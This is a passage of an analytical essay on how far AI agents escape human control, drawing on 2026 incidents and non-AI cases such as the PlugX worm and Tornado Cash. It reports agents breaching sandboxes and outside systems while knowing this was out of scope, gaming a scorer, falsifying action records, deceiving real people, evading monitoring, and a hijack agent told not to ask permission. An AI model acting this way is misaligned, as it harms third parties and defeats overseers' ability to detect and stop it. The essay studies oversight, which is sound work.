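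The prompt described the agents as designed for exploration, and all 18 explored. Totschnig would probably say that o3's final goal was exploration and that it chose ants as a subgoal, much as he says of Witkowski and Stathis's agent. An agent that refused to explore would have been more interesting, although the harness would still have queried it again.

An open-ended instruction does leave the model a real choice about what to pursue, as the critic says. Under a loose definition, o3 had some autonomy over its goals for ten cycles. But Szeider had given it that freedom, and it had no other task to do. A harder test would be to assign o3 another task halfway through, such as processing invoices, and see whether it stopped its work on the ants.

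## AI agents that crossed their limits in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI hadn't asked them to do this, and it had set up barriers to keep them off the internet. An agent that breaks one limit may still be confined by others, so the break-in may not refute the claim that people always grant a system its autonomy. To judge how free these agents were, we need to know who set their task, who supplied their computing power, which limit failed, and who stopped them and when.

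### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had the agents work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, and OpenAI let them study about 1,300 transcripts on its premises.

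Some of the tasks were probably unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's tests had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI also supplied the computing power. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual cybersecurity filters.

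OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But the agents all installed software from one shared service, and starting on 8 July, agents exploited flaws in it to get online. They also found they could use the service to leave messages for one another. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

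The agents' written reasoning helps explain why they attacked Hugging Face. Soon after they began exchanging messages, they worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about this scorer. In its report, OpenAI gives more weight to a search for solutions to copy. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

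The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator access to part of the company's computing system and downloaded four private code repositories. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway.

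Hugging Face was the first to stop the agents, cutting off their access on 13 July. It didn't know whose agents they were, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs.

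On 19 July, while agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's monitoring raised the alert that led it to act. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

The three investigators had good access but worked under serious limits. They had six days on site, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they found that it made errors and adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

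### Research on healthcare spending

An AI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website on 18 June. After running into blocks, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and three other government systems, Live Science reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The Medicare portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that contain individual claims.

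OpenAI owned the agent and presumably the computing power it used. The limits known to have failed were the Australian government's access controls. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government about the incident, which led to a parliamentary inquiry. The government criticised the delay.

That delay may have happened because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, in which case it had no reason to stop it. Or OpenAI may have found out early and kept quiet, in which case it could have stopped the agent but left the government unable to check its own systems. It's unclear from Live Science's account how much of the three months passed before OpenAI found out, or who ended the run.

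### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times in its own research environment to compare two simulated computer networks. It gave the agents the task of breaking into the simulated systems and retrieving a flag. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

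That is nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These percentages shouldn't be read as general rates for the models. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single line of activity. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

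In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which means they didn't escape from its sandbox. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended scope, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

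The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, AI agents began using DseWiki, a 25-year-old German site for programmers, to trade answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Estimates of the number of the agents' edits range from over 15,000 to nearly 17,000.

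The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the activity lasted six weeks, while Business Today (2026) reports about two months. The figures are compatible if the six weeks began with the successful edit and the two months with the first attempt, which would put the end in early or mid-July.

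Reuters reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. They published their findings on 4 September. The site's moderators had already started deleting pages in June, but an agent posted directions to a backup page.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong but indirect. About half of the agents signed with names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies, so the names are stronger evidence. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't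 have belonged in a report on that incident.

On that evidence, OpenAI set the tests and supplied or rented the computers. The agents reportedly used a flaw in the wiki to get around a restriction that let them read the internet but not write to it. The edits stopped abruptly after people or entities with ties to OpenAI visited the site, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew about the wiki roughly two months before the public did.

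Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told Reuters in September that he had counted 18 sites besides the wiki that agents had used between May and July, and that there were almost certainly more.

### Broken limits and missing limits

News reports often describe all of these agents as having escaped, but in some places there was little or nothing to escape from:

| Limit | How people had set it | What happened |
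|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents can't reach the internet | Network controls, with a shared service for installing software | Agents got through flaws in the service that its developer hadn't known about |
| OpenAI's test agents can't communicate with one another | Separate containers, but one shared service and, until July, one shared login | Agents left messages using access they already had |
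| Agents use only the specified flaw in ExploitGym | A written instruction | Agents disregarded it |
| Outsiders can't enter Hugging Face's or the Australian government's systems | The victims' own security | Agents got past it |
| AISI's agents leave real people alone | No specific instruction, and open internet access | Agents tried to deceive real people |
| The wiki agents can read the internet but not write to it | Reportedly, read-only access | Agents posted through a flaw in the wiki |

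OpenAI's agents set up their first message board in May without breaking into anything. The company had given them all the same login to the shared service, where anyone with that login could leave files for others to find. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but nothing enforced the separation. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was also unenforced.

AISI's case is more mixed. The institute says it didn't tell the agents to avoid social engineering, such as inventing people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. But OpenAI says the prompt told the agents where to work by identifying the networks they were supposed to attack and naming several systems that were out of scope.

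OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, uses the term "excessive agency" for agents that combine legitimate access in ways nobody intended, according to NDTV. NDTV suggests that the permissions people give agents may explain the incidents. That explanation fits the message board and AISI's open internet connection, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to get access that neither company had granted.

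### What the agents gained

For a time, some of OpenAI's agents had autonomy over permissions in part of their environment. On 26 June they gained administrator access to the shared service and created administrator accounts for themselves. They regained administrator access in July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

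Control over one service's access rules doesn't give an agent the power to keep running, however. OpenAI took the whole service offline on 5 July, including its administrator accounts. The agents also used computers that nobody had given them, including a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. They used those machines to run commands and move files, but the models that chose each step were still running in OpenAI's evaluations, so when OpenAI ended an evaluation, the agents in it stopped. An agent that had copied its own model to another computer could have kept running, which is why researchers test for self-replication separately.

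The agents' goals are harder to assess. Most of what they did looks like steps toward passing ExploitGym. But Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that might ruin their runs. Sacrificing an assigned task can be a sign that an agent has chosen its own goal.

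There are less dramatic explanations. Some of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. This looks more like drift or a habit from training than a goal the agents chose. Still, it is a reason to doubt that every agent was pursuing only its own assignment. According to OpenAI's report, messages between agents caused some of them to deviate from their goal.

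Training probably encouraged the rule-breaking too. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

### Thickstun and Schneier

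John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, interprets these incidents as AI systems successfully pursuing the objectives they were given, by means their operators didn't intend. He told Anadolu that people shouldn't treat every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI", and that the science-fiction scenario in which AI becomes too capable for humans to control doesn't seem to have happened. He also suspects that companies benefit from these stories, which he called "the sales pitch".

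Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, told Anadolu that some people first thought the Hugging Face attack was a marketing gimmick, but that similar behaviour had since appeared in other tests. "It went from, oh, that's interesting, to it's happening everywhere," he said. He compares agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person didn't want. His "perfect example" is an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, only for it to hack the gym's booking system and cancel another customer's reservation.

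Schneier also thinks the agents are trying to do what people asked, and says they "are not trying to be malicious". The two men disagree mainly about how important the incidents are.

Schneier has the better argument on that point. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and a company looking for publicity would probably not have kept quiet about the wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed that Claude models had escaped from testing environments three times. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test. OpenAI has since said that agents that bypassed controls or caused other problems affected dozens of third parties.

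Most of the documented cases come from tests in which people had deliberately switched off safeguards, though the agent in Australia was doing ordinary research. AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, agents running with the instructions and harness it uses for Codex customers compromised systems less than one percent as often as those with its lighter test set-up. But OpenAI ran those experiments itself, after the event.

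Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack understood the context, wrote that the attack was out of scope and took part anyway. This fits poorly with Schneier's explanation that agents cross their limits because they "misconstrue context and then do the wrong thing". A clearer instruction might have helped the man who wanted to go to Pilates, but the ExploitGym instructions were already clear.

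Thickstun is right that humans can stop these systems, in the sense that no public account describes an agent that kept running after its operator ended its run. But the ability to stop them didn't help Hugging Face in July.

### Being able to stop an agent and knowing that it needs stopping

The developers could stop their agents, but first they had to find out what the agents were doing. In the two best-documented cases, finding out took far longer than stopping them:

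| Case | When the activity began | When the operator stopped it | Time from alert to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July, with the first break-in | From 19 July, after Hugging Face had already shut the agents out | About five and a half hours |
| AISI's runs | 25 July | 28 July | Less than one hour |
| German wiki | 24 May, with the first successful edit | Apparently July | Unknown |
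| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown |

At AISI, it took up to about 72 hours to notice the problem and at most one hour to stop the runs. A faster kill switch would therefore have made almost no difference to how long the agents could act, but halving the time it took to notice could have cut it by a day and a half.

Knight Capital's staff couldn't find the source of their problem. OpenAI repeatedly had evidence of where the trouble was but didn't recognise how serious it was:

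- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service until it failed. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access.
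- On 7 July, after OpenAI had replaced the service and blocked the flaws it had found, the cyber evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own report, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine the company's response. The report is more credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as describing a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

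The repair in early July shows why an alert isn't enough. Staff treated the incident as a security fault in one piece of software and fixed that fault competently. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Replacing the service removed the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board was in use, and the model's agents soon found another way to exchange messages.

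Outsiders often noticed the problem first. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, the wiki's moderators were deleting pages in June, and a maintainer rejected the malicious code while AISI's agent was still running. They could protect their own systems, but only OpenAI and AISI could end the runs, and for days or weeks neither knew there was a reason to. Hugging Face couldn't ask the right company for help because it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

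As with Knight Capital, a defender of the second view could say that people had authority over the agents all along, even when they weren't using it. That is a good reply to the claim that breaking a limit makes an agent fully autonomous, and it explains why developers remain responsible for what their agents do. But unused authority is a very weak form of control. From 11 to 13 July, nobody at OpenAI was deciding what the agents could do to Hugging Face, and the agents would have behaved the same way if OpenAI had been unable to stop them.

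To shorten the delay, OpenAI now uses AI to monitor the written reasoning and actions of agents in training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had studied that incident for a month, and the next one will be harder to detect.

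AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and now requires a justification for giving agents internet access. On 28 September it reported that in later simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had, which suggests that the problem isn't fading with newer models. OpenAI then cancelled the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks.

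All such monitoring depends on records that agents can't falsify. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, an agent made the record show one action while it carried out another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may be compatible, since an accurate log can record a false output. The cases the investigators found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases.

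A company that knows it has a problem may still not know its full extent. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Earlier, on 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report describes no attempt to use those credentials against the tool. If agents had stopped the tool from raising alerts, OpenAI could still have ended the runs at any time, but it might not have learned for weeks that it needed to.

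## Software that runs without an owner or a paying operator

OpenAI could end its agents' runs because the models ran on computers it controlled. No one could stop an agent with autonomy in resources this way. Some software comes close to having that autonomy, but the two best examples are so simple that few people would call either one AI.

### A worm that outlived its operators' control

PlugX is a program that lets an intruder control someone else's computer remotely. According to the Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop one version of it. That version is a worm, so it spreads by itself. It copies itself onto any flash drive that someone plugs into an infected computer, and infects the next computer when someone opens the drive there.

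Each infected computer also contacts a fixed internet address and waits for commands. In September 2023, one of the worm's four known command addresses was available to rent, and the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that over six months, Sekoia received requests from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day.

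These figures count internet addresses, not infected machines. A computer's address can change from day to day, which inflates the six-month total, and all the computers in an office may share one address, which lowers it. The daily figure is probably the better guide to the number of infected machines. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reported that the worm was still active although its operators no longer controlled it. Aimé and Meslay didn't know the status of the other three addresses.

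So the worm needed no paying operator. The owners of the infected computers supplied the hardware and electricity, typically without knowing it.

Removing the worm was harder than taking it over. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia could trigger it on any infected computer with a single reply. But that left the worm on the flash drives, which could infect the computer again. The researchers also wrote a program that could clean a drive, but it worked only if the drive was plugged in at the time, and it altered the owner's folders. They concluded that the way the worm spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

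French police and Sekoia led an international removal effort. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks before the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. In ten other countries, the operation sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. Adding the 4,258 and the 5,539 gives only about a tenth of the number of addresses that Sekoia saw on a typical day, although the first figure counts computers and networks rather than addresses.

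An owner could remove PlugX by wiping her own computer, but no one could remove every copy, because no one could reach all the infected USB drives. The worm could survive without an operator, but it had no defence against a new one taking over. Anyone who held its command address could have sent instructions to the infected computers, and Sekoia acquired that address for a few dollars.

### Contracts that nobody can change

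Tornado Cash went further, because its developers deliberately gave up the power to change or stop part of it. They built it on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger kept jointly by a network of independent computers. Programs stored on a blockchain, called smart contracts, can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to rules in their code.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) explains how Tornado Cash worked. A user who wanted to hide where her money came from might deposit 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) in a contract that pooled many people's deposits, and receive a kind of password. When she later presented the password, the contract checked it and automatically sent 100 ether to a different account. An observer would have trouble telling which deposit the money had come from.

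Tornado Cash's developers could still update its pools when they uploaded the contracts in 2019. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed their ability to update at least twenty contracts. European trading firms must be able to withdraw all their orders with a single decision, but after the ceremony nobody could make a comparable decision about the pools. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on some optional features but not on the pools themselves.

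Criminals used the service too, including North Korean hackers. In August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, along with its website and 37 of its contracts. This barred Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued and lost, then appealed.

On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users. The law let the government block "property" in which a foreigner had an interest. Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be ownable and that ownership requires at least some control, usually including the right to keep other people out. Because nobody could keep anyone out of the pools or change, remove or disconnect them, the court held that they were not property and that the Treasury had no authority to block them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that Tornado Cash profited from the pools as a patent owner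 profits from an invention, finding that any fees came from other contracts, which people could still alter.

Willett noted that the sanctions hadn't stopped the pools' contracts from operating, either, and that the North Korean hackers could still retrieve their money.

The ruling interprets a word in a sanctions law, so it doesn't establish a general rule about software that nobody controls. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, points out that many organisations that run services on a blockchain keep some control over them, so the court's reasoning wouldn't apply to those services. The people behind Tornado Cash were still subject to the law. Dutch authorities had arrested one developer, and American prosecutors had charged two others with money laundering.

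Using a contract costs money even if the contract has no owner. Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for every transaction. The user can pay it herself, but the money she puts in her new account to do so might reveal who she is, so many users go through a middleman called a relayer. In Willett's simplified example, the gas costs 1 ether and the relayer charges 2. The relayer pays the gas and deducts both amounts from the withdrawal, so the user receives 97 of her 100 ether. The contract never runs out of money because it has no running costs between uses and each user pays for her own transactions.

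The pools are therefore a counterexample to the claim that somebody always keeps authority over deployed software. The people who built them chose their rules but can no longer change or withdraw them. Defenders of the claim can reply that the pools still depend on the people who run Ethereum's computers. If enough of them agreed to change the network's software, they could disable the pools, and if they all shut down their computers, the pools would stop. But this would require thousands of strangers to cooperate, whereas an owner with an off-switch could act alone.

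The pools are free of outside control, but they have almost no autonomy of any other kind. A pool does nothing until someone sends it a transaction, and then it only checks a password. It can't change its own permissions either, because the ceremony that locked out the developers also fixed the contract's rules.

### Who held Truth Terminal's money

Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, made the chatbot Truth Terminal from Llama 70b, a model that anyone can download. He gave it what CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* calls "limited autonomy" to post on X. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Somebody then created a cryptocurrency called GOAT in response to its posts, and by October some people were calling Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

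The bot could not spend any of this money. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* explains that it could only generate text, so it couldn't create a token or make a trade. Ayrey said on X that he managed its wallet, that its 1.25 million GOAT tokens were gifts, and that he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar entity. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* instead says that bitcoin withdrawals needed the approval of both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council. People approved the spending in both accounts, which could both be true if they describe different wallets or different times.

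Ayrey said that the bot wrote its posts without his intervention. If so, it had autonomy in action over its posts but not over its money.

In early 2025 a non-profit foundation, the Truth Collective, was set up to manage the bot's cryptocurrency and intellectual property until AI systems can legally own property and pay taxes, dev.ua reported. Ayrey's stated aim is for the bot to become a "sovereign, independent entity", but for now people make the decisions. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, to secure the bot's future, on the condition that the buyers hold the tokens responsibly.

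Giving an AI system legal ownership wouldn't settle who controls it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, proposed a new kind of legal entity for AI agents in July. Schulz, Robinson and Moles (2026), in *Social and Ethical Implications of Fully Autonomous AI*, expect AI systems to acquire legal personhood in the near future and think they may soon own property as people do. They also ask, hypothetically, what would happen to capitalism if such systems became workers, investors and consumers. But a child can own a house without being able to sell it, and a company owns its bank account while its directors decide what to do with the money. Similarly, an agent could legally own its wallet while someone else held the password.

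### Locking out the maker

A developer could solve the password problem by locking herself out, as Tornado Cash's developers did. Modern processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. If a program creates its wallet's key inside an enclave and never reveals it, the developer can't take the money.

Suppose the stationery shop's owner rebuilds her purchasing agent this way, and it now also orders supplies for other shops for a small commission. It earns $200 a month and pays $100 for its server and $250 for access to a model, so it loses $150 a month. With $900 in savings, it can pay its bills for six months. In general, an agent with savings S, monthly costs c and monthly income y can pay its bills for S ÷ (c − y) months, or indefinitely if its income covers its costs.

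If the agent finds more customers and starts earning $400 a month, it is paying its own way. An advertisement could truthfully say that it supports itself and that its maker can't touch its wallet. But other people can still cut off almost everything else it needs:

| What the agent needs | Who supplies or holds it | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| The key to its wallet | The program in the enclave | Nobody, if the enclave is secure and the owner has no way to install updates |
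| A server | A hosting company | The hosting company, by closing the account or unplugging the machine |
| A model | An AI company | The AI company, by closing the account or withdrawing the model |
| Income | The shops that use it | The shops, by going elsewhere |

An enclave protects a program from tampering, but not from losing power. The AI company can also change what the agent buys without touching the program in the enclave, for example by replacing the model with one that prefers cheaper suppliers. And if the owner kept a way to install updates, perhaps to fix bugs, she can use it to replace the program with one that sends her the money.

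The agent could reduce its dependence on any one supplier by keeping accounts with three hosting companies and four AI companies. It would then keep running if it lost one, but every company would still expect payment and could refuse its business. Even an agent that earned enough to support itself would therefore depend on companies it didn't control.

### An agent built to run at other people's expense

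Criminals have tried to get around this problem by using suppliers without their knowledge. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy made to look like an AI model that someone had left open to the internet. An attack program found it and sent the decoy its complete instructions, evidently for a real model to carry out. Symantec published its analysis on 21 October.

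Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a program whose operators hadn't provided a model to make its decisions. It was built to find models that other people had left unprotected and use them to plan break-ins. The instructions authorised up to 100,000 steps without human approval and came with about 74 tools. They directed the model to look for new victims, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the instructions also told it not to ask permission.

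Some of the tools searched for more open models and leaked access keys. Symantec, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, called this "a design meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". If one victim noticed the bill and closed the connection, the tool could move to another.

Symantec's evidence doesn't show that the agent stole data or recruited other systems, although TechRadar's article says it did. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the honeypot didn't execute the attacker's tools, so Symantec saw only what the operators wanted a model to do. The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were from people or programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys, so the total doesn't measure how far this agent had spread. Symantec didn't report how many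 victims the agent had, if any.

Even if the agent worked exactly as designed, it wouldn't own itself. Its operators wrote its goals, would presumably receive the mined cryptocurrency, and could stop it by shutting down the program that sent the instructions. Anyone else would find it hard to stop, because each victim could cut off only their own model.

Other attackers have used stolen computing power in a similar way. Sysdig, a security company, began tracking the theft of access to AI models in 2024 and later documented a tool that sent its full instructions to someone else's model with every request. Amazon captured the records of agents that found AI applications, extracted their access keys and tested which keys still worked, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. That activity ran from 3 October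 to mid-November 2026. Amazon couldn't verify all the results in the records, but it thought with moderate confidence that the attackers were using a framework in which a person assigns each target and objective.

These agents can use stolen keys to run more attacks, so they are in one sense closer to supporting themselves than Truth Terminal was. But they depend entirely on other people's models, and would lose access to them if every victim set a password and every AI company cancelled its leaked keys.

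### Whether models can copy themselves

An agent would be much harder to stop if it could copy its own model to new machines and keep the copies running. AISI tests for this ability in *RepliBench*, which it published in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions. A model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a high score doesn't mean that it was reliable.

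AISI concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of replicating itself. They had trouble getting past identity checks and setting up lasting copies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that two newer models had success rates above 60 percent on its self-replication tests. AISI still thought that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously.

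These results are from 2025, and the models AISI tested in July 2026 were considerably more capable. The 2025 tests measured what models can do when asked, so the results aren't evidence that any system has done the same outside a test.

### Simple programs and capable agents

These cases suggest the hypothesis that simple software has been the hardest to stop, and that the most capable agents depend most on computing power that others supply.

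| System | What it can decide | Who pays to run it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlugX | Almost nothing | Owners of infected computers | Each owner, on her own computer. Whoever holds the command address can delete many copies |
| Tornado Cash's pools | Whether a password is valid | Users, directly or through relayers | Nobody, unless the people who run Ethereum act together |
| Truth Terminal | What to post | Probably Ayrey or his foundation | Whoever runs the model. X can also close its account |
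| Symantec's agent, as designed | Whom to attack and how | Victims | Its operators. Each victim can cut off only her own model |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Nearly every step | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Hardware requirements explain this pattern. PlugX fits on a flash drive and runs unnoticed on an old office computer, but a language model needs much more storage and computing power. A model with N parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about N × b ÷ 8 bytes if each parameter is stored in b bits. Truth Terminal's model had 70 billion parameters, so it takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 35 gigabytes if compressed to 4 bits. The compressed version would fit on a flash drive, but an ordinary office computer would run it very slowly, if at all. Larger models need several specialised chips, which are expensive and usually sit in data centres whose owners charge for their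 use.

These are only two examples of hard-to-stop software. PlugX persists because it hides on thousands of drives, and the pools persist because their developers gave up control and a large network keeps Ethereum running. Simplicity only made these arrangements cheap. A thermostat is simple too, and anyone can unplug it. Worms have also existed for decades, while capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, so there has been less time for an agent to get loose and be found.

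Hackers' behavior offers some support for the second half of the hypothesis. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers studied records that hackers had accidentally left online, and found that the hackers mostly used closed models, which only their developers can run or license. Some appeared to use compromised business accounts instead of paying for their own computing power. Hackers have good reason to avoid companies that could ban them, yet these hackers kept using those companies' models. But the records included the histories of products such as Claude Code and Codex, whose users mostly rely on closed models, so the sample probably exaggerates how common closed models are among hackers.

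### What open-weight models change

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download, and so can't stop an agent that runs on a downloaded copy. Meta released Llama this way, so it couldn't have shut down Truth Terminal, which ran on Llama, by closing an account. If the shop's self-supporting agent switched to an open-weight model, no company could withdraw the model or replace it with another.

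The agent would still need a machine to run on, and the machine's owner could still turn it off. So open-weight models weaken the hypothesis without refuting it. With them, the agent depends on any one of thousands of hosts instead of a few AI companies. This matters in practice because a few companies can coordinate, and each can watch for misuse across all its customers, whereas a hosting company may see only that a customer is using a lot of computing power.

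Many of the possible hosts wouldn't need to be paid. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that in early 2026 two security firms, SentinelLabs and Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. The servers were in 130 countries, and nearly half could take automated actions as well as generate text. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. Between March and May, another firm, Zenity Labs, observed three operators taking control of exposed servers. One of the operators directed an automated attack tool at a French auction site.

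An agent that moved among these servers would combine the persistence of PlugX with some of a language model's abilities. Symantec found roughly this design, which is the best reason to doubt that the hypothesis will last. Each owner could protect her own server with a password, but nobody could set passwords on all of them.

Many of the exposed servers, however, probably run small models because their owners have ordinary hardware, and a small model would be worse at planning a long attack or recovering from mistakes. An agent that switches models every few hours also has to keep its instructions and records somewhere, and whoever controls that place can change or delete them. In Symantec's case, the operators remained in charge because their own program sent the instructions.

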